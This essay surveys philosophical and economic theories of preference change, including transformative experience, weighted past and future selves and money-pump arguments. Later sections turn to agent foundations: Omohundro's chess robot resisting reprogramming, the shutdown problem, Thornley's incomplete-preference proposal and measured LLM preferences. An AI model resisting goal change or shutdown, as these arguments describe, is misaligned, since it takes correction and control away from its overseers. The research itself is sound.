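The father in Ullmann-Margalit's example knew how he would change, but in *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people facing such choices often do not know how they will change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry "Transformative Experience" credits Paul with reviving interest in the subject.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, considers someone who decides whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. To compare the expected utilities of the two choices, this person must assign a value to being the parent of their own child.

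Paul argues that people cannot judge how much an experience would be worth to them if they have never had one like it. She explains why with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physics of colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When Mary leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then she cannot know whether it will delight or frighten her. Even if someone told her that she would feel joy, she would not know what joy at seeing red is like, so she could not say how much the experience would be worth to her.

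Paul thinks first-time parents are in Mary's position. Nothing they have done before is similar enough to pregnancy, birth and the care of their own newborn to tell them what these will be like. The missing value affects both options, so a person who stays childless because they imagine parenthood would be miserable is choosing no more rationally than one who has a child because they imagine it would be wonderful. Paul concludes that this common way of deciding is irrational, not that having children is.

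Other reasons for having a child do not solve the problem if the experience matters enough. Suppose someone assigns a value of 5 to passing on their genes. If living as a parent could be worth anything from −50 to 50 to them, they still cannot work out whether to have a child.

Parenthood may also replace a person's core preferences. A career-driven person may come to care most about family. Even a complete description of family life would not then tell them how to value it, because their present and later selves would value it differently. Bykvist explains that this change raises the question of which self to consult, which is a separate problem from the newness of the experience. Someone who tastes durian for the first time learns something new without becoming a different person. Someone returning to a country where they once lived may know exactly what life there is like and still expect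 it to change them.

### Finding a value without the experience

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate how good an experience would be without fully knowing what it is like. Most people who have never broken a leg know enough to avoid it. A childless person can ask parents, watch how they behave, and draw on similar experiences, such as looking after a baby niece for a week. Each of these sources gives only partial knowledge, but decision theory requires only probabilities for how good or bad parenthood would be.

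Paul had anticipated the appeal to other people's reports. *Transformative Decisions* (Reuter and Messerli, 2018) quotes her as writing that "current science doesn't pronounce on how you'll respond". Averages over large groups describe parents in general, but people react to parenthood very differently.

Pettigrew responds by treating your reaction to parenthood as one more uncertain fact. Suppose that, among people who resembled you before they had children, 70 per cent now value parenthood at 8 and the other 30 per cent at −4. Your expected value for parenthood is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−4) = 4.4. If you value a childless life at 4, you should narrowly prefer to have a child. This is the familiar method of making future tastes part of the state of the world, with probabilities taken from other people's reports. It assumes that you can tell who resembles you, and that one person's 8 means the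 same as another's.

Paul objects that a choice made from such statistics would not be authentic, because the person would not be relying on their own grasp of the life in question. This objection is weaker than the original one, since it accepts that the person can calculate an expected value but denies that they should decide such a personal matter that way. There is also some evidence that parenthood and similar changes are not unusually hard to predict. Mathony and Messerli compared studies of how well people forecast their own happiness and found that people were wrong about transformative experiences no more often than about other experiences.

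Reports from parents have another weakness as a guide, because parents answer with the preferences they have after having children. Geißler and Laude reported in 2016 that about a fifth of parents regretted parenthood, which suggests that a typical childless person would probably not regret it. But the parents' answers do not show that the choice was right by the preferences they started with. The same limit applies to the approval of the patients who kept the option that researchers had preselected for them.

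People can also choose on grounds other than what the experience will be like. Reuter and Messerli propose that a person list everything that matters to the decision, give each item a weight, and check whether the known items are enough to decide. Suppose your partner's wishes have a weight of 0.5, money 0.2 and the unknown experience 0.3. Your partner wants a child, and money favours neither option, so each option gets 0.1 for money. Having a child then scores at least 0.6 (0.5 + 0.1) and remaining childless at most 0.4 (0.1 + 0.3), however unpleasant parenthood turns out to be.

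This works only because no item can contribute more than its weight. If the experience could be worth anything from −50 to 50, it could outweigh the rest. Reuter and Messerli asked people how much various considerations mattered to such decisions, and found that the experience often had too little weight to prevent a rational choice. Chituc, Paul and Crockett replied in 2021 that people may give it little weight because they find it hard to evaluate.

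In her own solution, Paul also gives up on predicting how good the experience will be. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what life as a parent is like and who you would become. Mary can want to find out what red looks like without knowing whether she will enjoy it. But Paul requires authentic choices to rest on an imaginative grasp of the outcome, and a wish to discover something unknown does not provide one. A person who chooses this way is also still following a preference they have before the change, and her proposal gives no reason why the later self should accept it.

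### One person as a committee

Pettigrew's main proposal addresses that question directly. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, for whom the present self makes the decision. The value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · [α₁U₁(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)],

where s runs over the possible states and P(s | a) is how likely the person now thinks s is if they choose a. Uᵢ is the utility function of the self at time i, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Both the utilities and the weights can differ from state to state, because different choices produce different future selves.

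The formula uses only the present self's beliefs. Pettigrew reasons that all the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if the present self uses its best estimate. But they do not all want the same things, so a self whose utilities were ignored could complain.

His main example is Aneri, who has been offered work as a conservation officer and a place on a police training programme. Conservation work would allow her some self-direction, while police work would allow her very little. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating. But research on police recruits suggests that training leads them to value conformity more, and if that happens to her, the job will suit her very well. Suppose her selves value the two careers as follows.

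| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self in that career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If Aneri gives weight w to her future self as a police officer, the police career has a value of 2(1 − w) + 18w, or 2 + 16w. Conservation has a value of 6 whatever the weights, so she should join the police only if w is greater than ¼. Police work scores about 7.3 if all three selves have equal weight, but 3.6 if w is 0.1.

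The threshold for w depends on how much her future self would value police work. If that value were 7 instead of 18, w would have to exceed 0.8. Her opinion of conservation work as a police officer does not matter, because she never becomes a police officer if she takes the conservation job.

The selves' utilities also need a common scale. Doubling all of one self's utilities doesn't change that self's ranking, but if the 18 becomes 36, the threshold falls from 0.25 to about 0.12. Like Strotz, Pettigrew accepts that comparing a person's selves is difficult, and he devotes a chapter to possible ways to set the scale.

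Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2020 that none of this is necessary, because a rational agent should maximise expected utility by their present utilities alone. On this view w is zero, and Aneri should choose conservation. If she cares now about what her later self will want, her present utilities should already reflect this. The reply is convincing if utilities merely summarise a person's choices, since any weight Aneri gives to her future self will show up in her choices. Pettigrew, however, regards utilities as real states of mind that exist before the choice, so he can distinguish what Aneri values now from the utilities she uses to decide once she has taken her other selves into account.

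### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew points out that giving equal weight to a person's past, present and future selves, though it seems fair, can favor giving up a desire that is hard to satisfy. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society can either campaign for reform or train herself to value things as they are. Reform would bring a modest improvement, which all three of her selves value at 3. If she adapts instead, her past and present selves value the result at 2 and her future self at 6. With equal weights, adapting scores about 3.3 and reform scores 3.

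Pettigrew finds few rules of rationality that determine the weights, and regards those few as closer to moral requirements. He also offers considerations that a person might reflect on. These draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters is often how closely two selves' minds are connected, not whether they belong to the same person.

In Parfit's best-known example of this kind, a young Russian nobleman who is a socialist signs a document giving away the land he will inherit. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should still refuse because the older man is in an important sense no longer the person she made the promise to, and so can't release her from it as people normally can.

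Pettigrew concludes that people may reasonably give more weight to selves whose values are close to their present ones. The woman in the oppressive society can then give little weight to a self who has come to approve of the oppression. Selves who share few of a person's memories and beliefs may also count for less, which gives some support to discounting the distant future.

A past self's preferences can count too, although the philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew compares a past self to a grandmother who gave up her own interests to educate her granddaughter and hoped that she would go to university. After the grandmother's death, the granddaughter may reasonably count that hope in favour of going. Similarly, someone who has benefited from their younger self's sacrifices may give some weight to what that self wanted.

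Giving more weight to similar selves is awkward because the more Aneri's values would change in the police, the less her future self counts. Her present self therefore largely decides how much their disagreement matters. If she does become a police officer, weighting selves by their similarity to her new self will produce different weights. Pettigrew's theory therefore doesn't need a single ranking that lasts a lifetime, but it does need a set of weights that is given and authoritative at the moment of choice. His considerations can guide someone who is choosing the weights, but two people could reflect on all these considerations, set different weights and choose different careers without either making a mistake.

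### Preferences built from reasons

The formula for V(a) takes what each self values as given. In *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed an explanation of how people come to value what they do. In their theory, options have properties, and only some of these motivate a person at a given time. The person's ranking of sets of properties, called the weighing relation, stays the same. Their preferences change when different properties become motivating.

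Suppose Lena can take a well-paid job abroad or stay in a worse-paid one near her family. From best to worst, she ranks the possible outcomes as both good pay and family nearby, only family nearby, only good pay, and neither.

| What motivates Lena | The job abroad offers | Staying offers | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only | Good pay | Nothing that counts | Go abroad |
| Family only | Nothing that counts | Family | Stay |
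| Pay and family | Good pay | Family | Stay |
| Neither | Nothing that counts | Nothing that counts | Indifferent |

At 22, Lena may think only about pay and want to leave for a distant job. If she has a child and being near her parents starts to matter to her, she will want to stay. She has learned nothing new about the job, since she always knew how far away it was, and its pay may not have changed. Stigler and Becker would look for a hidden price behind her change of mind, while Dietrich and List attribute it to a change in which facts count as reasons for her.

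The fixed weighing relation rules out some preferences. Whatever motivates Lena, she cannot strictly prefer a well-paid job abroad to an equally well-paid job near her family. Nor can she prefer the job abroad to a worse-paid one at home while both pay and family motivate her. If she later does, because she has come to care more about money than about being near her parents, her weighing relation must have changed. The theory does not explain how that happens, or why a property starts or stops motivating someone.

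David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli, in a book on decision theory also called *Preference Change* (2024), argue that the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference, a description that Dietrich and List came to accept. If so, their theory still assumes fixed preferences over the properties of jobs, and derives changing preferences over jobs from them.

Strohmaier and Messerli sketch a model in which even fundamental preferences can change. They imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who both prefer medicine to physics and witness a patient's death. The experience has an intensity of 7. Doyle's commitment to his preference is 6, so he switches to physics, while Paris's is 8, so she stays in medicine. Commitment differs from strength of desire, since a fickle lover may want someone intensely and forget them within days. The model takes people's levels of commitment as given.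 To test it, researchers would need to measure the intensity of an experience without relying on whether it changed anyone's mind, which Strohmaier and Messerli admit would be difficult.

### Choosing how to see one's life

Doyle did not choose to lose his preference for medicine, but in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim and colleagues, 2021), people partly choose their preferences by adopting worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. When they evaluate a future outcome, they give some weight to their current worldview and some to the one they expect to have. The weights depend on a trait that Bernheim and colleagues call mindset flexibility.

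Suppose Aneri has already joined the police and cannot leave. Her future there is worth 2 by her present worldview and 18 by one that prizes order and conformity. If her flexibility is f, she values a future in which she has adopted the second worldview at 2(1 − f) + 18f. When f is 0.1, this comes to 3.6, which is more than the 2 she expects if she keeps her present worldview. When f is zero, she judges everything by her present worldview and sees nothing to gain from changing it.

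Bernheim and colleagues use the same calculation as Pettigrew, but the weight has a different role. Pettigrew wants to help Aneri decide how much her future self should count, while Bernheim and colleagues treat her flexibility as a fact that helps predict what she will do. A more flexible person has more reason to adopt a worldview that makes the most of their circumstances, which can look like deliberate sour-grapes adaptation.

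This theory comes closer than Dietrich and List's to removing fixed preferences, because people choose the standards by which they judge their lives. But to explain that choice, it takes as given the worldviews a person could adopt, how each would judge an experience, and how flexible the person is. If Aneri became less flexible with age, explaining why would require another theory with its own assumptions.

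In Arrow and Debreu's model, a person's fixed preference ranking both explains her choices and serves as the standard for judging her welfare. Mindset flexibility can explain why one officer comes to accept police work while another, who began with the same values, goes on hating it, but we cannot use it to judge whether the first is better off or has only lowered her standards.

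## Arguments that rational agents end up with fixed preferences, 2008–2026

Aneri might reasonably accept police training that would change her values. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that a sufficiently advanced artificial agent would usually refuse such a change. His argument belongs to agent foundations, the study of what idealised agents must be like. Economists generally assume fixed preferences, but writers in agent foundations often claim that any capable agent will end up with them.

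### The chess robot

Omohundro's example is a robot that wants only to play chess. Suppose it expects to play 100 games of chess a week, and its owner offers to reprogram it to value checkers as well. It would then play 50 games of each. The reprogrammed robot would be content with this, but the robot has to decide while it still values only chess, so it compares 100 games of chess with 50 and resists.

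This argument assumes that the robot already has a goal, can foresee what a new goal would make it do, and can prevent the change. It also assumes that the robot judges the change entirely by its present goal. In Pettigrew's formula, the robot gives its future self a weight of zero, as Isaacs recommends.

The goal must also concern the world rather than the agent's own success. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) compares a robot that wants to win chess games with one that wants the highest possible number in the register that counts its wins. The second robot can raise the number without playing chess. Similarly, someone who wants only to have their desires satisfied, whatever those desires are, has no reason to protect their current ones.

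Omohundro allows some exceptions. The robot accepts the new goal if its owner would otherwise scrap it, because 50 games of chess are better than none. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another case, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even though revenge takes resources, and tells others about it to deter attacks. In each case, the old goal determines whether the new one is worth adopting. The old goal came from whoever built the robot, and the argument would work equally well if that goal were to burn books.

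### A money pump that works against foresight

Omohundro also argued that an agent without a utility function would tend to acquire one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles, using up fuel without getting anywhere better. Competition and natural selection work against such weaknesses only when a rival is exploiting them. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for all its weaknesses before any rival exploited them. Omohundro concluded that it would come to behave as if it maximised expected utility.

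This is a coherence argument, which holds that an agent that does not act as if maximising a utility function will lose something by its own standards. Critics of the stamp collector example replied that the collector could foresee the loss and stop trading. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) answers with a money pump that works because the victim looks ahead.

He imagines an academic in 1955 with an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, each time because the better title outweighs the small difference in pay. But the academic prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because $1,000 is too much to give up. A corrupt dean could exploit this by announcing three offers in advance:

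1. The academic can pay $20 to keep the full professorship, and the dean will make no more offers.
2. An academic who refuses to pay can exchange the full professorship for the associate post.
3. An academic who also refuses the second offer can exchange the full professorship for the assistant post, or keep it.

The academic reasons backwards from the third offer, where they would take the assistant post. They prefer the associate post to that, so they would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave them with the associate post. They would rather have the full professorship, even at a cost of $20, so they pay. They could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

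According to Gustafsson, the argument assumes that the academic knows all the offers and trusts themselves to choose rationally later. It also assumes that each choice must depend only on the options still open, which he calls decision-tree separability. He counts a set of preferences as irrational if it would lead to such a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely, so the argument does not show that people with circular preferences often lose money.

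It also assumes that the academic's preferences stay the same throughout, so it cannot show that a rational agent's preferences never change. Von Weizsäcker's piano seller also loses money, but may have a complete and transitive ranking at every moment. To rule out changes in preferences, a theorist also needs Omohundro's argument about the chess robot.

### Theorems that assume completeness

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as proof that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose something worse than another available option. Thornley argued that no such theorem exists.

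Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function if and only if they meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, which concerns how the agent ranks gambles. The theorem does not mention losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they concern degrees of belief. The complete class theorem mentions inferior choices, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness in his own derivation.

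Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responded with a short theorem. It describes an agent by the price it would pay to switch from any possible world to any other, and proves that if nobody can pump money out of the agent, its preferences are transitive. Shah pointed out that this description assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. He and Thornley came to agree about the mathematics, but not about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Shah thought readers should not expect an informal summary of a theorem to list every assumption.

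### Markets as committees

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, had already argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a system can avoid exploitation without a complete ranking. He describes an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom. The agent isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent agent would be willing to swap back and forth for free. Since it never swaps, nobody can make it pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the pizza it started with.

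Wentworth models this agent as a committee of subagents, parts of the agent that each have their own utility function and can veto any change that makes them worse off. He shows that when the number of options is finite, such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycle. In Pettigrew's group of past, present and future selves, a large gain to one self can outweigh a loss to another. The veto rule prevents such trade-offs in Wentworth's committee, so many pairs of options stay unranked.

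A market works like such a committee, because nobody in it has to accept a trade that makes them worse off. Yet generally no utility function describes what the market as a whole buys. Suppose Rosa always spends two thirds of her money on tea and the rest on coffee, while Sam does the reverse. Tea and coffee each cost £1 a packet, and together Rosa and Sam have £90. If Rosa has £60 of it, they buy 50 packets of tea and 40 of coffee. If she has only £30, they buy 40 of tea and 50 of coffee.

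Someone who saw only prices and total spending would see the market make different choices from the same options. The division of wealth is a hidden variable that depends on earlier trades and who gained from them, so Wentworth called the market's preferences path-dependent. The market also has no preference between the two divisions, because neither Rosa nor Sam would agree to give the other £30. Wentworth suggested that people might be committees of this kind too. His argument did not cover uncertain outcomes, and he described extending it to them as an open problem.

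### John, David and the pizza

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind, after Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded him that the 2019 model included trades but left out contracts. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the new argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) and suggested an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

In their example, they have to share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

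| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Suppose two agents both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how anchovy compares with either. No utility function can represent their joint preferences by treating each disagreement as a tie, because anchovy would have to equal both mushroom and pepperoni, although pepperoni ranks above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences with this pattern strongly incomplete.

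The original example involves several random offers, but one offer is enough to show how a contract helps. Suppose John and David are equally likely to receive a mushroom or an anchovy pizza. If they get mushroom, someone will offer to exchange it for anchovy. If they get anchovy, someone will offer to exchange it for pepperoni. John would veto the first exchange and David the second, so they would keep whatever they received.

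Before they know which pizza is coming, they can both sign a contract giving up these vetoes. A mushroom pizza then becomes anchovy, and an anchovy pizza becomes pepperoni. Their chance of anchovy is still one half, but the other half is now pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom.

This simple contract may not work if the odds are uneven. Suppose the chance of mushroom is one quarter. If they always accept both exchanges, they will end up with pepperoni three times in four, and David would do better without the contract. They can solve this by accepting the exchange from anchovy to pepperoni only one time in three. Pepperoni then replaces anchovy in a quarter of all cases and anchovy replaces mushroom in another quarter, so the chance of anchovy remains three quarters.

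| Chance of receiving mushroom | Agreement | Final mushroom | Final anchovy | Final pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | Keep both vetoes | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| ½ | Accept both exchanges | 0 | ½ | ½ | 2 | 2.5 |
| ¼ | Keep both vetoes | ¼ | ¾ | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| ¼ | Accept both exchanges | 0 | ¼ | ¾ | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| ¼ | Accept the second one time in three | 0 | ¾ | ¼ | 1.5 | 2.75 |

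When the chance of anchovy stays constant, the only change is from mushroom to pepperoni. That is an improvement for both John and David whatever the exact numbers, so there is no need to compare their utilities.

John and David draw lots when they sign the contract. There is a one-in-three chance that David gives up his veto, and their joint ranking becomes pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom. Otherwise he keeps it, and they prefer both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom but never trade anchovy for pepperoni or the reverse. A utility function can represent these preferences too, by giving anchovy and pepperoni the same number. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a group with strongly incomplete preferences can always gain from another contract of this kind, and that if its members keep signing such contracts, the group will eventually behave like a single utility maximiser.

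Rosa and Sam shared the risk of rain and sun in the same way. Once a mushroom pizza has arrived, John would rather use his veto, just as Rosa would rather break her promise once it rains. Both contracts benefit everyone only when people judge them before they know the outcome. Afterwards, either exchange of pizza makes one of the two people worse off.

### What the contract requires

Completing the joint ranking in this way depends on four conditions.

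- John and David must have similar beliefs about the offers. Suppose John thinks the chance of mushroom is 90 per cent and David thinks it is 10 per cent. Each then expects to be the one who usually gives way, and no combination of probabilities makes the contract attractive to both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the two might use bets or insurance to get round such disagreements.
- Someone must enforce the contract, because whichever pizza arrives, one of them will regret having signed. Many real contracts are incomplete for this reason. A single agent made of subagents would need some way to bind itself.
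- They must plan ahead. If vegetarians nearby are offering sausage pizza in exchange for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is valuable even to someone who dislikes it. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their subagents look ahead when they sign but not when they use their vetoes. This fits a short-sighted agent whose preferences a designer or evolution has shaped in advance.
- They must agree on terms. When the chance of mushroom is one quarter and they always accept the first exchange, neither loses if they accept the second between one time in six and two times in three. John wants the highest figure in this range and David the lowest. If they cannot settle on one, they will keep their vetoes.

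Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who think that real markets do not behave like a single agent. They ask why, if a missing contract would benefit everyone, nobody has become rich by arranging such contracts for a fee. One possible answer is that many contracts cost more to arrange than they are worth. Another is that people would rather not reveal some of what they know about their own preferences, which can prevent a deal even when both sides would gain.

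### Keeping the gaps

Thornley had a practical reason to defend incomplete preferences. He hoped they would solve the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI agent that lets people switch it off, doesn't try to make them do so, and is otherwise useful. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) summarise the difficulty in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and one with the opposite preference will try to make them press it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley therefore proposed an agent with a gap in its ranking, so that it would have no preference between a shorter and a longer period of operation. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent might have reason to close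 the gap.

Agents with gaps in their preferences can also be money-pumped. Thornley gives the example of someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar comes with one of them. If they start with the egg and a dollar, they could trade both for the album, and then trade the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar.

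However, they don't have to make the second exchange. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, someone who had given up the egg and the dollar would keep the album.

Thornley shows that this policy never requires people to act against their current preferences if their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the offers. Suppose someone turned down A and must now choose between B and C. They prefer B to C, but the policy rules out B because they prefer A to B. By transitivity they also prefer A to C, so both remaining options are worse than A. Someone who had foreseen this choice would not have turned down A.

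Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. At the second exchange, the egg with the dollar is no longer available, so he regards having given it up as a sunk cost that should not affect the choice. He thinks the person's mistake was to make the first exchange. Thornley's policy is less demanding than McClennen's resolute choice, because it uses past options only to settle choices that the person's present ranking leaves open. But it violates decision-tree separability, so anyone who accepts that principle will reject the policy.

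The economist Michael Mandler argues more simply in *Economics without Preferences* that people who cannot rank two options can protect themselves by keeping what they have or following their usual practice. In his view, economists lost their reason for assuming completeness when they stopped explaining preferences by quantities of pleasure. They still assumed that people can compare detailed plans for a lifetime of consumption in every state of the world.

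Keeping the status quo prevents losses but can mean missing gains, as it did for John and David. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen treats avoiding losses and not missing gains as separate requirements. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

Petersen sets out a rule meant to meet the stronger requirement. It builds on Bradley (2015), who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rational preferences can be incomplete as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Under the rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and chooses one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier stage.

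Thornley proposed a similar rule in reply to Wentworth and Lorell. If an agent's preferences can be represented by several utility functions, it should reject a plan when another plan does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. Suppose an agent has both John's and David's utility functions. With even odds, accepting both exchanges scores higher on each function than refusing both, so the agent accepts them. It gets the benefit of the contract without signing one or adding new preferences.

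Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replied that an agent can use probabilities, and that if it has no idea what it missed, the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. This weakens Wentworth and Lorell's argument that agents will complete their own rankings, but a designer who knows more than the agent might still complete its ranking.

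Principles for choosing between gambles can also conflict when preferences are incomplete. Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses two such principles, which the pizza case can illustrate. Stochastic dominance requires the single agent to accept both exchanges, because this gives it the same chance of anchovy and replaces mushroom with pepperoni. Statewise maximality allows it to regard refusing as no worse, because it cannot rank the two outcomes in either state. Refusing leaves it with mushroom instead of anchovy if mushroom arrives, and with anchovy instead of pepperoni if anchovy arrives. Whether the agent misses a sure gain by refusing therefore depends on whether it should compare the overall chances of each pizza or the outcomes in each state.

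A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's rule merely "frontloads all the trammelling". Trammelling occurs when an agent's plans and past choices close the gaps in its ranking in practice. An agent that plans for every contingency at the start and never departs from its plan may later behave just like an agent with a complete ranking. But the gap could still show in separate choices. The agent might take the egg one time and the album another, and refuse to pay even a small amount to change its chances of getting one or the other.

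Gaps in an agent's preferences may also be hard to preserve. An agent that prefers the egg to the album has a reason to resist reprogramming that would reverse this preference, just as the chess robot resists a new goal. But an agent that cannot rank the two has no such reason to resist being made to prefer the egg, because it was already willing to choose the egg. Thornley acknowledged this as a serious limitation of his proposal, because an agent that became able to rank shutdown against continued operation might begin to resist being switched off.

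### Tossing a coin and keeping to the result

Scott Garrabrant, who also works on agent foundations, rejects a different condition, independence, in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (2022). It requires that if you rank B at least as high as A, you still do so after mixing the same chance of a third option C into both. In symbols, A ⪯ B if and only if pC + (1 − p)A ⪯ pC + (1 − p)B.

In Garrabrant's theory, an agent can strictly prefer a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes. Suppose John now cares only about getting pepperoni and David only about getting anchovy. Each gives his favourite a utility of 1 and the other pizza 0. If they rank options by multiplying their expected utilities, either pizza for certain scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a coin toss between the two scores ½ × ½ = ¼. They prefer the toss because it gives both of them a chance. This preference violates independence,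 which implies that replacing half the chance of pepperoni with a chance of anchovy should make no difference, since the two pizzas score the same.

If the coin lands on pepperoni and they apply the same formula again, pepperoni scores 0 and another toss scores ¼, so they would pay for a second toss, then a third, and so on. They can avoid this by agreeing beforehand to accept the first result.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a later essay, argues that an agent can drop independence without being irrational or exploitable. It points to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything. John and David would then accept pepperoni because they chose to toss once, even though their formula now favours another toss. Gustafsson defends independence as well as completeness, and an agent that keeps to its earlier plans like this again violates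 decision-tree separability. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume completeness, so someone who accepts gaps in a ranking has little reason to accept those arguments.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

A December 2025 paper by Benavoli and colleagues gives a different reason to allow incomplete preferences. Developers often train AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine which assumes a complete ranking will treat this person as irrational. In their model, a machine is always willing to leave decisions to a fully rational person, but not necessarily to someone it treats as irrational.

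They solve the shutdown problem by dropping the continuity axiom. A shutdown instruction should have absolute priority over the machine's other tasks, just as fuel efficiency had priority over acceleration for Helen. No amount of success at the other tasks can outweigh disobeying the instruction. Thornley's proposal relies on a gap in the machine's ranking, while this one gives the machine a ranking that no ordinary utility function can represent.

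Whether capable agents must have complete preferences was still disputed in 2026. Thornley's and Petersen's rules are a good answer to the claim that gaps in preferences inevitably lead to losses, if an agent may consider its earlier options and plans. Gustafsson's argument is convincing only to those who think an agent must ignore them. Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect some groups to complete their preferences, but only where the members can make and keep the necessary agreements.

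Even where such agreements are possible, they do not explain where preferences come from. With even odds, John and David end up ranking pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. With a smaller chance of mushroom, their joint ranking also depends on how well each of them bargains and on the result of the random draw. The joint ranking is endogenous because it depends partly on the offers they expect, but their individual rankings are exogenous. The argument starts with David liking anchovy and would be the same whether he got the taste from his parents, an advertisement or years of eating it. If he stops liking anchovy after signing, the contract still binds him, as Rosa's contract for tea bound her.

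## AI systems that acquire preferences and influence ours, 2018–2026

Economists and AI researchers generally assume that each agent has well-defined preferences, beliefs and an identity. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer pointed out that the designers of an AI system must specify what it aims for, where one agent ends and the next begins, and to some extent how it forms beliefs. For example, a company that runs a thousand copies of a shopping assistant must decide whether they are one agent or a thousand agents that bid against each other.

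Developers of today's language models make these choices only indirectly. They train a model to predict text and then adjust it, often by rewarding the kinds of answers human raters prefer. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares such a reward to an incomplete contract. Nobody can specify the right response to every situation, so even if the finished system optimises something, its developers cannot be sure what. Researchers therefore study a model's preferences much as an economist studies Maria's taste for coffee, by observing what it chooses.

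### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Each model could answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

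They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome x a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, the model picks x about 84 per cent of the time. If the averages are equal, it picks each outcome half the time.

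Larger models fitted this description better. If a model chose between each pair of outcomes at random, its preferences would form a circle, like the stamp collector's, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets did this. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

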